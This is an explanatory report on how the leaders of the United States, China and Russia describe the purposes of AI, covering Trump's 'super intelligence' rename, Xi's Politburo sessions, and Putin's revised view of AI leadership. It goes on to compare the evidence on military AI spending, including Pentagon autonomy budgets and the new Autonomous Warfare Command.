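# The United States, China and Russia in the AI race: what their leaders want AI for

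## What does it mean to race toward AGI, and how can a government's purpose be read?

The United States, China and Russia all treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and officials and journalists commonly describe their rivalry, especially between Washington and Beijing, as a race. Their leaders describe the prize differently. On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told a White House press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, citing CBS News. Six days later, President Vladimir Putin said in Moscow that having even the newest AI "no longer guarantees technological superiority", according to the English text of Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow*.

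The two presidents may disagree about AI, or they may have had different kinds of AI, different contests, or different audiences in mind. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no official definition, and companies, forecasters and academics each define it differently. A race to AGI therefore has no agreed finishing line, and two governments could both claim to have reached AGI, or argue for years about whether anyone had.

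Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In US government language, however, "super intelligence", or SI, is now a name for AI in general. Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the American broadcaster VOA explains SI to its readers as another name for AI. Trump's remarks to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, reproduced in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), fit this meaning. He said that Americans invented SI and that it is already spreading prosperity, which describes technology that already exists. An American promise to win SI is therefore not, by itself, a promise to build superintelligence, and readers who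 miss the change of name will see a far more radical programme in Washington's speeches than the words support.

Beijing's view of the new name is less clear. The White House said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used cooler wording, saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the phrase, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported.

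A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier last year may be ordinary now. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Governments find compute easier to count and block than ideas, which is why export controls, the limits a government puts on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, play such a large part in the rivalry. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, as opposed to its invention, and a country can be good at one and poor at the other. A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military or policing purposes, as most AI does.

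Automated science is different from automated AI research. Automated science is AI that forms hypotheses, runs or directs experiments and analyses the results in fields such as materials, energy or biology. For example, a system might propose a new battery electrolyte, have a robotic laboratory mix and test it, and use the result to choose the next candidate. Automated AI research is AI that improves AI itself. For example, a model might write training code for its successor, test a hundred small changes and keep the ones that help.

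Scientific discoveries and automated AI research affect a race differently because falling behind has different consequences. A rival who did not invent a new battery can read the patent or buy the battery, and get most of the benefit a few years late. (Discoveries with direct use in weapons are an exception, since their owners will hide them.) Automated AI research might instead let progress feed on itself, so that even a short delay could matter a great deal. If two developers follow the same path six months apart, and capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as far along. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the leader would be 64 times as far along. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and progress could be slower because experiments need chips and chips take time to make. But a government that expects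 a short delay to matter this much has a reason to hurry that does not apply to one that wants AI for inventions such as batteries.

### Three contests under one name

VOA writes that Washington and Beijing are "racing to dominate the next generation" of AI, a phrase that could describe at least three different competitions.

One competition is over adopting AI, with governments trying to get it into factories, clinics and ministries faster than others do. Putin was speaking of adoption when he said that Russia wants AI in every area of the economy and of people's lives, as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported. Several countries can do well at this at once, and they do not need their own frontier models. Many Russian companies still use American and Chinese models despite official talk of technological sovereignty, according to Главком's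 *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting.

Competition for military advantage is different because only relative strength counts. If both sides' air defences improve equally against each other's drones, neither side gains much. Much military AI also uses small models. A drone that must track its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot needs a cheap image recogniser that fits on board, and a frontier model would be useless there. However, better general models probably help directly with cyber operations and intelligence analysis.

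A state seriously competing to build AGI first would have to gather compute in a few places, pay for very large training runs, attract or keep the best researchers, and at some point tell someone that AGI was the aim. In a New York Times report summarised by Главком, Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, estimated that a serious rival to the leading models would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars. Spending that much would only put a state among today's leaders.

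Evidence for one of these contests is poor evidence for another because the contests call for different things. A health ministry that gives every doctor a chatbot is interested in adoption, but this doesn't show that its government is trying to build AGI, since the ministry could have licensed the chatbot from abroad. An army that orders a hundred thousand self-guiding drones wants to win battles, and the order isn't evidence of an AGI project either. Proof of an AGI project would be some evidence for the other two contests, because a government that had paid for the world's best general model would very likely offer it to its generals and industries too. Writers often make the mistake of counting drones, chatbots and data centres together as evidence of a race to AGI.

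Data centres are the hardest items to classify by purpose, because the same building can be used to train a frontier model, answer bank customers' questions or sort through drone footage. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That policy would suit a president who wanted to reach AGI first, but it would equally suit one who wanted the investment at home or worried about foreign armies getting at the machines.

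A state's wish for a sovereign model can also look like a bid for AGI. A sovereign model is a general AI model that a country builds and controls at home, so that no foreign power can switch it off or shape it. TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* quotes Putin as saying in November 2025 that "entire leading countries are competing for their own fundamental language models". This sounds like a race, but a sovereign model only has to be domestic and good enough, so a country can want one without trying to be first or to build AGI.

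### Four kinds of evidence and their biases

Outsiders cannot see what a government wants, but they can look at what its leaders say, what its official strategies contain, what it spends money on and which systems it has deployed.

Speech is the easiest of these to produce, and leaders adapt it to their audience, as Trump did in November. On the 6th, he used the word "GOLD" when writing about American states that might attract AI investment, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. On the 19th, he stressed American leadership to the APEC leaders and rejected "globalist regulation". In a single appearance on the 20th, he spoke both of winning and of setting joint guardrails with Xi. This was his first major speech to a domestic audience after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Fresh off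 China trip, Trump bobs and weaves in freewheeling press conference*. Putin also varies his message. A week before the Moscow speech, at a press conference in Shenzhen after meeting Trump and Xi, he claimed that Russia has a global advantage in AI, according to the state outlet RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Russia is short of advanced chips, which gives Putin an obvious motive for saying that the newest AI is not enough, though he may still be right.

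Reporters also add their own slant. Putin held a meeting on AI in the Kremlin on 10 April 2026. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) gives its key topic as tying AI to national defence. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026), which appears to cover the same meeting, gives the main topic as faster adoption and a stable technological base. Someone who read only one of these articles would come away with a confident but incomplete idea of what the Kremlin wants. Transcripts are better evidence than summaries, and a remark that is awkward for the speaker deserves more weight than one that flatters him.

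Official strategies have nearly the reverse fault: they cover everything, because officials consult every ministry and every ministry wants a mention. Putin's remarks were already this broad at the April meeting where he announced a body to work out Russia's AI strategy. He named the economy, public relations, the social field, education, healthcare, logistics, industry, defence and security as fields that AI and related technologies are changing, according to *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026). A reader can't tell from this list which fields matter most. The informative parts of a strategy are numerical targets, deadlines, agencies that have to answer for the results, and changes from the previous edition.

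Spending is harder to fake, but it is easy to miscount. All three governments keep part of their military spending secret, so any published total for military AI is probably too low by an unknown amount. In the United States, private firms fund most frontier work, so an analyst who looks only at the federal budget will miss most of the American effort and overestimate the country's focus on weapons. Including private money creates the opposite problem, because companies build data centres to win customers, and their spending is weak evidence of what the president wants. Converting Russian spending into dollars makes the Russian project look smaller than it is, since an engineer in Novosibirsk costs much less than one in California. Headlines also tend to appear when a sum is announced, well before it is paid. An American president requests money, Congress approves some of it, an agency signs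 contracts, and the contractor is paid over several years.

Deployed systems are the best evidence of the four, because a government that uses a system daily has accepted its costs and failures. Demonstrations do not count as deployment. Pravda.ru reported that robots danced a ballet for Putin and the president of Kazakhstan at the Moscow conference, but this does not show that Russia has a robotics programme of any size. Some deployed systems are kept secret, while others become known through war. Russia's enemies examine the wreckage of its drones and publish what they find, whereas China has not fought a major war since 1979 and leaves no such evidence. Counting the military AI seen in combat would therefore make China look less interested than Russia, for reasons that have little to do with intent. Systems in service today also reflect decisions made some years ago, when AI could do much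 less.

### A test for priorities

Because these biases run in different directions, agreement between the kinds of evidence is worth more than any one of them. A purpose counts as a government's priority when its statements (both speeches and strategies), spending and deployed systems all point to it. A purpose found only in statements is an aspiration or publicity. If a government funds and deploys systems for a purpose it hardly mentions, it probably prefers not to discuss that purpose, and its silence should not count heavily against treating it as a priority.

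The test needs two adjustments. First, spending should be measured against what a state can afford, because poor governments spend less on everything. Главком reports that Russia lacks modern chips, investment and specialists, many of whom left after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so low spending there may reflect limited means rather than a lack of interest. Second, a government cannot deploy AGI because nobody has built it yet, so the nearest equivalent to deployment is the compute and staff that a government has actually assigned to the goal.

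American chip policy gives mixed evidence of the government's purpose. Trump says that he wants to keep the American lead in AI. *The latest from Trump's press conference* (Ordoñez and Myre, 2026) reported that by May 2026 his administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which are both on a Pentagon list of firms with links to the Chinese military. On 20 November, according to KJZZ, he said that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept none going at all. These positions do not flatly contradict each other, since an advanced chip can still be a generation behind the best. But on this evidence, keeping compute from China is not a settled American priority. The administration may not yet have a single purpose. KJZZ reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours the sales, while the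 treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, is more hawkish, and that Trump has acknowledged both views.

Even perfect information would leave the purpose of some projects unclear, because some technology has both military and civilian uses (dual use). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear warheads and also does open research on fusion and new materials. Suppose such a laboratory buys a supercomputer for $500 million and gives 60 per cent of its running time to weapons and 40 per cent to open science. An analyst who classifies spending by owner will count all $500 million as military. One who goes by running time will count $300 million, and one who goes by published papers, which come only from the open work, may count nothing. A more detailed schedule would not settle the question. If researchers use the machine to train a model that predicts how metals behave under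 extreme pressure, the model is useful to both the warhead designer and the fusion physicist, and there is no fact about which of them it was for. An analyst can at best state the counting rule and give a range.

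## What do Trump, Xi and Putin say AI is for?

Trump, Xi and Putin all talk about AI mainly as a way to make their countries richer, and all three also include science among its uses. They say much less about war in public, and none of them sets AGI as a national goal in his main speeches on AI. They differ most over winning. Trump says whoever leads in AI wins. Xi tells foreign audiences that rivalry with the United States should not become a zero-sum contest. Putin once held a view close to Trump's but now says having the best AI is not enough.

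### Trump: winning, and then guardrails

Trump's administration was talking about a race well before he renamed the technology. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan contained more than 90 federal measures to speed up innovation, build American infrastructure and strengthen US leadership, according to a later White House fact sheet that 1news.az's *Белый дом: Трамп открывает эру суперинтеллекта* translated into Russian. In the plan's introduction, officials wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem (roughly, its chips, models, applications and customers) would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country could win that race without building AGI, because winning depends on how much of the world uses its products.

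Trump described a larger but vaguer prize when he addressed the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he said, two months before the slogan drew attention in November. RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a partisan conservative site, reproduced the passage at length. Trump compared the technology with the Industrial Revolution and the internet but did not explain what the winner would get. He rejected any "globalist scheme" of control and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", leaving abuses to the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies. The slogan supported this position, because if leading is everything, then any rule that slows American companies helps China.

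A week later he made the new name official. His executive order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, uses the existing legal definition of AI, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition that reflects what today's frontier systems can do. If Congress or the president adopts a narrower definition, SI might come to mean only the most capable AI, and readers would have to interpret American speeches about it differently.

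Trump's reason for the change is that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and Business Today quotes his comparison in the title of *'AI is like fake news'*. Hindustan Times offered the more political explanation that the public has turned against AI over electricity prices and jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order seems to respond to this discontent. It credits AI with letting Americans do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain of human endeavour", and it mentions no military use.

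On 28 November Trump complained on social media that a Fox News journalist had used the old term, and said that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US financial markets regulator), would soon make the new one mandatory, according to Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).

Trump gave his fullest list of uses on 17 November in Manila, in a speech to the leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Head Topics' *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila* (2026) quotes him putting economic growth first, then jobs, then "the mysteries of science and medicine", and ending with the protection of "our people, our security and our values". He also claimed that AI had solved in minutes medical problems that people had worked on for 50 years, but he gave no example in the quoted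 remarks. He had also put wealth first when he addressed American states earlier that month, so the emphasis on growth probably reflects more than a wish to please the ASEAN countries, which he was inviting to develop the technology with America.

Three days after Manila, back at the White House, Trump repeated the slogan and went on to talk about data centres. According to RedState's *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech* (2026), he said that American companies that built data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", and that if American communities turned the buildings away, "China will take all of them". He told local people to bargain, saying that a company in Louisiana was paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved and that residents elsewhere were receiving $10,000 each. At this press conference, winning SI meant getting American towns to accept large, unpopular buildings,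 which is very different from a plan to reach AGI first. He added that he had not yet told his own staff about the tax, which suggests that he had hardly planned this approach.

Trump also said that the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", so he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ described this as a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China.

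In September Trump wanted no new limits on AI. He promised at the UN to encourage it, posted two days later that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported, and said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did show some caution that month, telling the UN that "we have to be careful" and agreeing to a channel with China for handling AI incidents. In November he accepted, at least in words, limits that his main rival would share, although he had still rejected global regulation the day before the press conference. He had moved from policing AI through American law enforcement alone to doing something jointly with Beijing. This was compatible with his continued wish to win, because the country that is ahead can stay ahead under a limit that binds both equally.

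Trump may have had domestic reasons for the announcement. KJZZ linked it to a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and reported that in the midterms voters from both parties had shown opposition to unchecked data-centre growth. That pressure gave him reason to sound careful whether or not he had changed his mind about AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, so his mention of them is weak evidence of a new policy.

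### Xi: initiative at home, human control abroad

Xi speaks about AI less often than Trump, and much of what he says to Chinese officials reaches the public only as a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency. The most informative summaries cover the study sessions of the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Communist Party officials. At these sessions, the members listen to an expert, and then Xi sets the party's line.

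The Politburo held such a session on AI on 31 October 2018. Xi called AI a strategic technology and said that developing it quickly would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted China to control the core technologies itself. He listed uses in industrial upgrading, in services such as education and healthcare, and in government, including smart cities and public security. Public security covers policing, so Xi openly named a surveillance use as part of a programme for running the country better.

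When the Politburo discussed AI again on 25 April 2025, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for two and a half years. Xi now put more emphasis on self-reliance, especially in advanced chips and basic software, and told officials to concentrate on applications. He admitted that China had gaps to close. He also wanted AI to change how scientists do research, and he called for regulation, describing the risks as unprecedented and asking for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Xi did not set out AGI as the goal in either session. His instruction to favour applications suggests he was focused on the competition over adoption, although self-sufficiency in advanced chips would be just as useful to a country that wanted to build AGI.

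Xi sounds different abroad. At the White House on 24 September 2026, according to The Business Times, he said that the United States and China have "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and must keep it "always under human control". Business Today reported that he linked this to managing the whole relationship and keeping competition within limits. He said the two countries could avoid the Thucydides trap, the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders he advocated "AI for all". Trump says that Xi has also agreed to the joint guardrails. This would fit what Xi said in September, but the claim comes from Trump.

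Business Today concluded that Washington is focused on its lead while Beijing publicly stresses oversight and safety. But comparing Trump's and Xi's diplomatic speeches will exaggerate the difference between their aims. Xi was speaking as a guest in Washington, and his government, which objects to American chip controls, gains if people see AI as a shared responsibility and not as a prize. He had spoken to his own officials of winning the initiative, whereas Trump talks about winning even in front of the United Nations.

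Xi's call for human control of AI may be sincere. The Communist Party wants authority over every important institution, so it has its own reasons to dislike machines that nobody controls, and Xi had also asked for controllable AI at home. But "under human control" doesn't specify which humans, so the phrase also covers a police force that uses AI to watch a city.

### Putin: from ruler of the world to public good

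Putin made his best-known remark on AI on 1 September 2017, in an open lesson for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl. He told them that whoever becomes the leader in this field will be the ruler of the world, a line quoted in *Наш ценностный код*, an article by the Russian news agency Regnum. People who repeat the line usually leave out what he said next. He said it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia led in AI it would share the technology with the world, as it does with nuclear technology. In context, the remark was at least partly a warning about someone else taking the lead.

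Putin repeatedly objected to a Western monopoly in AI. At the 2023 AI Journey, an annual conference that the state-controlled bank Sber holds in Moscow, he said that the West must not have one and promised a more ambitious strategy with money for supercomputers, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. At the 2025 conference he gave a mostly non-economic reason, that language models spread information and so can shape how whole countries see the world, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He therefore wanted a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models, which he considered vital to sovereignty, Bryanski (2025) reported in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*.

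On 26 November 2026, at the same conference, Putin explicitly took back the Yaroslavl remark. He recalled saying that the leading country would become master of the world, then said that the situation had "changed dramatically", according to Pravda.ru. To lead now, he said, a country must also get people and autonomous systems to work well together and reorganise its management, production and social services around them. He predicted that as AI spreads into everyday work, it will stop being an exclusive commodity and become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize", in TASS's translation. In 2017 he had called a monopoly undesirable.

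Most of the speech was about what Russia should do with AI, and much of it concerned independence. Putin wants to ensure that no one abroad can stop everything by pressing a button. He said this had already happened to Russia when foreign partners "simply left" and abandoned the enterprises that relied on them. For Putin, a sovereign model is also partly a means of deciding what Russians read and believe. He said a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing, so he asked institutions to digitise archives and other reliable material for training Russian models. According to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*, he also wants every smartphone sold to include a screen where users choose their AI applications, with Russian ones among the options.

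Putin also linked AI to Russia's shortage of workers and shrinking population, calling it "a real opportunity to overcome limitations". Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* reported that he expects autonomous systems to replace mid-level specialists in some fields. He can present this as good news because workers are scarce. An American president could hardly do the same. Fear for jobs is one cause of the backlash that Trump is trying to calm, and he promises that AI will create jobs.

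Regnum reported that, within the economy, Putin wants AI used first in science and new industrial technology, including in digital design bureaux and laboratories. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* adds that in September he had ordered data for training sovereign models to be collected centrally, and that the government must prepare a way for scientists to use software based on Russian AI and report by 1 March 2027.

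Putin also named dangers. He said specialists call October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks using AI. He wants rules on which actions an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may not take without a human, but he also warned against excessive bans, which he thinks cannot work.

Reports of Putin's remark about military AI differ. Kommersant reports him saying that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, including in the military sphere, and Vedomosti quotes him in nearly the same words. TASS's longer English version has "instrument" instead of "weapon", describing an instrument "both for creation, as is always the case, and for causing harm", including in military and security matters. The Russian words for tool (*orudie*) and weapon (*oruzhie*) differ by a single consonant, so somebody may have misheard or mistyped. The longer sentence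 makes better sense with "tool", since few people would describe a weapon as being for creation. In either version, Putin was describing a risk and did not say that Russia wants AI in order to fight. This is only weak evidence that Russia has no such aim, because a president whose army is at war has good reasons not to discuss its weapons at a bank's conference.

### A judgement about AI, or a poor country's argument?

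Putin's revision could be an honest change of mind about the technology, or it could be what any leader who lacks the resources to compete at the frontier would say. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a piece on a Bulgarian commentary site, considers both explanations and guesses that each is partly true.

In 2017 Putin said that leadership in AI would be enough to dominate the world. Now he says that having the newest AI is not enough for technological superiority. He has not said that it is unnecessary, and he still wants Russia to occupy "a leading position". His continued funding of Russian foundation models is therefore consistent with his playing down what the best models can do for their owners.

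This view has some merit as a judgement about the technology. Factories that bought electric motors a century ago gained little until they rearranged the work around them, which supports Putin's point about reorganising management and production. His request that investors move their money towards ready-made applied products follows from that point. Speaking at a conference run by a bank, he also gave a realistic warning that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive, that their long-run commercial success is "most likely not guaranteed", and that banks lending for them should take this into account, according to Sputnik. Pogled.info's own argument for this view, that American, Chinese and Russian models are now only percentage points apart on specialised tests, is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with the number of Russian companies that still prefer foreign models.

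The case for the other reading rests on timing and on Russia's means. Russia could not match American technology companies' spending in 2017 either, but competing at the frontier cost far less then, and a president could plausibly tell schoolchildren that their country could lead. Since then the price of a leading model has risen enormously, and Western export controls have cut Russia off from the best chips. According to Vedomosti, Putin conceded in the speech that some countries invest much more, and said that Russia's advantage lies in its intellectual resources. He also named shortages of electricity, grid capacity and complex components as bottlenecks. These admissions are awkward for him, which makes them more believable than the rest of the speech. Only a week earlier, in Shenzhen, he had claimed a global advantage for Russia in AI, which he would have had no need to do if he had really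 concluded that leadership matters less.

Putin probably revised his view when he did because Russia lacks the means to compete, but that doesn't settle whether the new view is correct. A country that could not compete would say that the competition matters less whether or not this was true, so his statement is weak evidence. His argument is reasonable for AI that spreads through an economy the way earlier technologies did. It would fail if automated AI research let one developer pull steadily away from the others, because a monopoly would then be both possible and worth having. In that case, Putin's 2017 remarks would look more accurate than his 2026 ones.

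### The three compared

A handful of speeches is a small sample, and some researchers have instead counted themes in official strategies. Papyshev and Yarime (2023), in *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence*, analysed 31 national strategies. They sorted what governments promised to do into 13 functions, such as national security and training workers. They also grouped the texts using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words which tend to occur together. The functions fell under three broad roles for the state: development, control and promotion. Every strategy contained all three, but post-Soviet and East Asian countries gave most weight to development, in which the state is heavily involved in innovation, while the United States favoured promotion, which leaves the lead to private firms.

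This matches the speeches fairly well. Putin and Xi give instructions to officials, whereas Trump tries to remove obstacles for companies and threatens them with taxes when they look abroad. But the study covers strategies written before the boom in generative AI, and the share of a text devoted to a subject shows only how much officials wrote about it.

| Leader | Uses named, roughly in his order | Stated view of winning |
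|---|---|---|
| Trump | Economic growth; jobs; science and medicine; security (Manila, November 2026) | Whoever wins SI wins, and America must keep its lead. Since November he has also wanted joint guardrails with China. |
| Xi | Industry; education, healthcare and other services; government, including public security (2018). In 2025 he added a change in how scientists do research. | At home, China should win the initiative in technological competition. Abroad, the two leading powers share responsibility for AI and should keep their rivalry within limits. |
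| Putin | Science and new industrial technology first; then the wider economy and daily life, with AI also making up for scarce labour and protecting Russian independence and values (November 2026) | In 2017, the leader in AI would rule the world. In 2026, the newest AI does not guarantee superiority and nobody can monopolise it. |

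## How much of the three states' AI effort is military?

Trump, Xi and Putin rarely dwell on war when they talk about AI, but all three countries' armed forces are buying it. The American military spends a lot on AI, though far less than private investors do. The Chinese army buys many kinds of AI from many suppliers, but outsiders see only the purchases it chooses to publish. Russia probably devotes the largest share of its AI effort to war, because it is fighting one and has little money to spare, but it doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate that share.

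Most military AI now in service consists of narrow models that do a single task, such as finding vehicles in video. The main exceptions are in planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations, where armed forces already use the same general models as everyone else.

### What AI does in an attack

Military planners describe an attack as a chain of steps: detecting an object, identifying it, ranking it against other possible targets, deciding whether to attack, and striking. AI can help with any of these steps or take it over, so the phrase "AI weapon" means very little unless it is clear which step uses AI.

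Detection is the most common use. Drones and satellites send back far more video than analysts can watch, so a model draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle, a launcher or a person, and gives each box a confidence score. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, describes its Maven Smart System as a platform that combines sensor data "for real-time object detection".

A model identifies the object by comparing it with labelled examples to determine whether it is a tank or a tractor, and perhaps whose tank it is. This is hard because real targets are rare. Suppose a model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks. It recognises 95 per cent of the tanks and mistakes only 1 per cent of the other vehicles for tanks, which would be a good result in a laboratory. It will then flag about 47 tanks and about 100 tractors, lorries and buses, so two out of three alerts are false. The numbers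 are invented, but any search for rare targets has this problem. An army can tolerate that error rate if an analyst checks every alert, but a drone that attacked everything it flagged would mostly hit the wrong vehicles.

Ranking targets is simpler. Software scores each target by its value, how soon it is likely to move and which weapons can reach it. People decide how much each factor counts, though officers in a hurry may forget this.

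The decision to attack includes a legal judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and all three states say that people remain responsible for it. AI can still shape the decision. An officer who has an hour to review 200 AI recommendations has 18 seconds for each, so the officer's approval may mean very little.

In the strike itself, AI mostly keeps a jammed drone on a target that its pilot has already picked, which is called terminal guidance. In autonomous selection, a person sends the drone to an area and the drone picks what to hit. The two look the same to people on the ground, which makes claims about autonomous weapons hard to check.

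### The United States: requests and appropriations

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the American approach on 9 January 2026 in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as his department is now also called. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and named seven projects, each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three projects are about fighting and cover new tactics with and against AI-enabled systems, better simulations, and AI agents that help manage a battle "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" ("kill chain" is the usual military term for the targeting chain). Two more concern intelligence. The last two would give commercial models to the department's three million staff and build agents for its office work.

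Hegseth calls military AI a race throughout the memorandum and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The race he describes is mainly to adopt AI. He wants officials to measure how quickly units take it up, and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing, and proposes no government model to compete with theirs. He does not mention AGI, although the strategy also has a classified annex. He told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, a demand central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

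In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with the leading American laboratories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for AI agents that would do military and administrative work. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million of the $200 million. Even at their maximum, the four contracts total only $800 million, so the Pentagon is a prestigious customer for these companies but not the main source of money for developing their most advanced AI.

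Far more money goes to drones. The Pentagon listed autonomy separately for the first time in its request for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). It asked for $13.4 billion, plus $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The $13.4 billion included $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and $210 million for ground robots, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The aircraft figure includes remotely operated machines, which a pilot may steer for the whole flight, and covers wings and engines as well as software, so spending on AI itself must be lower, by an unknown amount.

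It is also hard to tell how much of the requested $13.4 billion Congress granted. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes a search of the budget documents that found words such as "autonomous" in hundreds of separate programmes. An analyst would have to follow each programme through the final law and then guess how much of its funding was for autonomy.

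The request for fiscal year 2027 was several times larger. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and supplying troops under attack, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported, and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. Most of the total was for one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the group's request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million.

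Congress had granted almost none of this by the autumn. The Pentagon had placed $1.1 trillion of its request in the ordinary budget and $350 billion in a proposed reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the $350 billion under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Nearly all the money for DAWG, the Pentagon's main drone programme, was in the reconciliation bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). But Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported that the spending bills in Congress did not include reconciliation money, so they left out DAWG's $54.6 billion.

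The House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the House's spending bills, offered DAWG $1 billion and a counter-drone task force another $1.4 billion, according to its *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*. The $1 billion was under 2 per cent of the request for DAWG but more than four times the group's previous budget. Congress had passed neither of the year's two main defence bills by 3 September. On 30 September Hegseth was still urging it to approve the $350 billion, Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reported. Senator Mitch McConnell, a fellow Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, argued for regular appropriations instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*.

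Congress had not granted the $75 billion, and much of it was not for AI, so the figure does not measure American spending on AI warfare.

Private investors put about $286 billion into the American AI industry in 2025, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Oroszország kavarja a botrányt a kiberháborúban, de már látszik a gyenge pontja* (2026), an article on Russia in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for autonomy was less than 5 per cent of that, and even the full $75 billion would have been about a quarter. The comparison is crude, because it sets private investment beside a budget that includes airframes, and it leaves out secret programmes. But it suggests that most of the American AI effort is not military.

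Hegseth's most ambitious step is a new headquarters for autonomous warfare. In April 2026 he promised a "sub-unified" command, one that sits under an existing command, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). On 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would be the first new combatant command since Space Command in 2019. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test a way of buying weapons in which front-line users work directly with manufacturers. Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare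 Command*.

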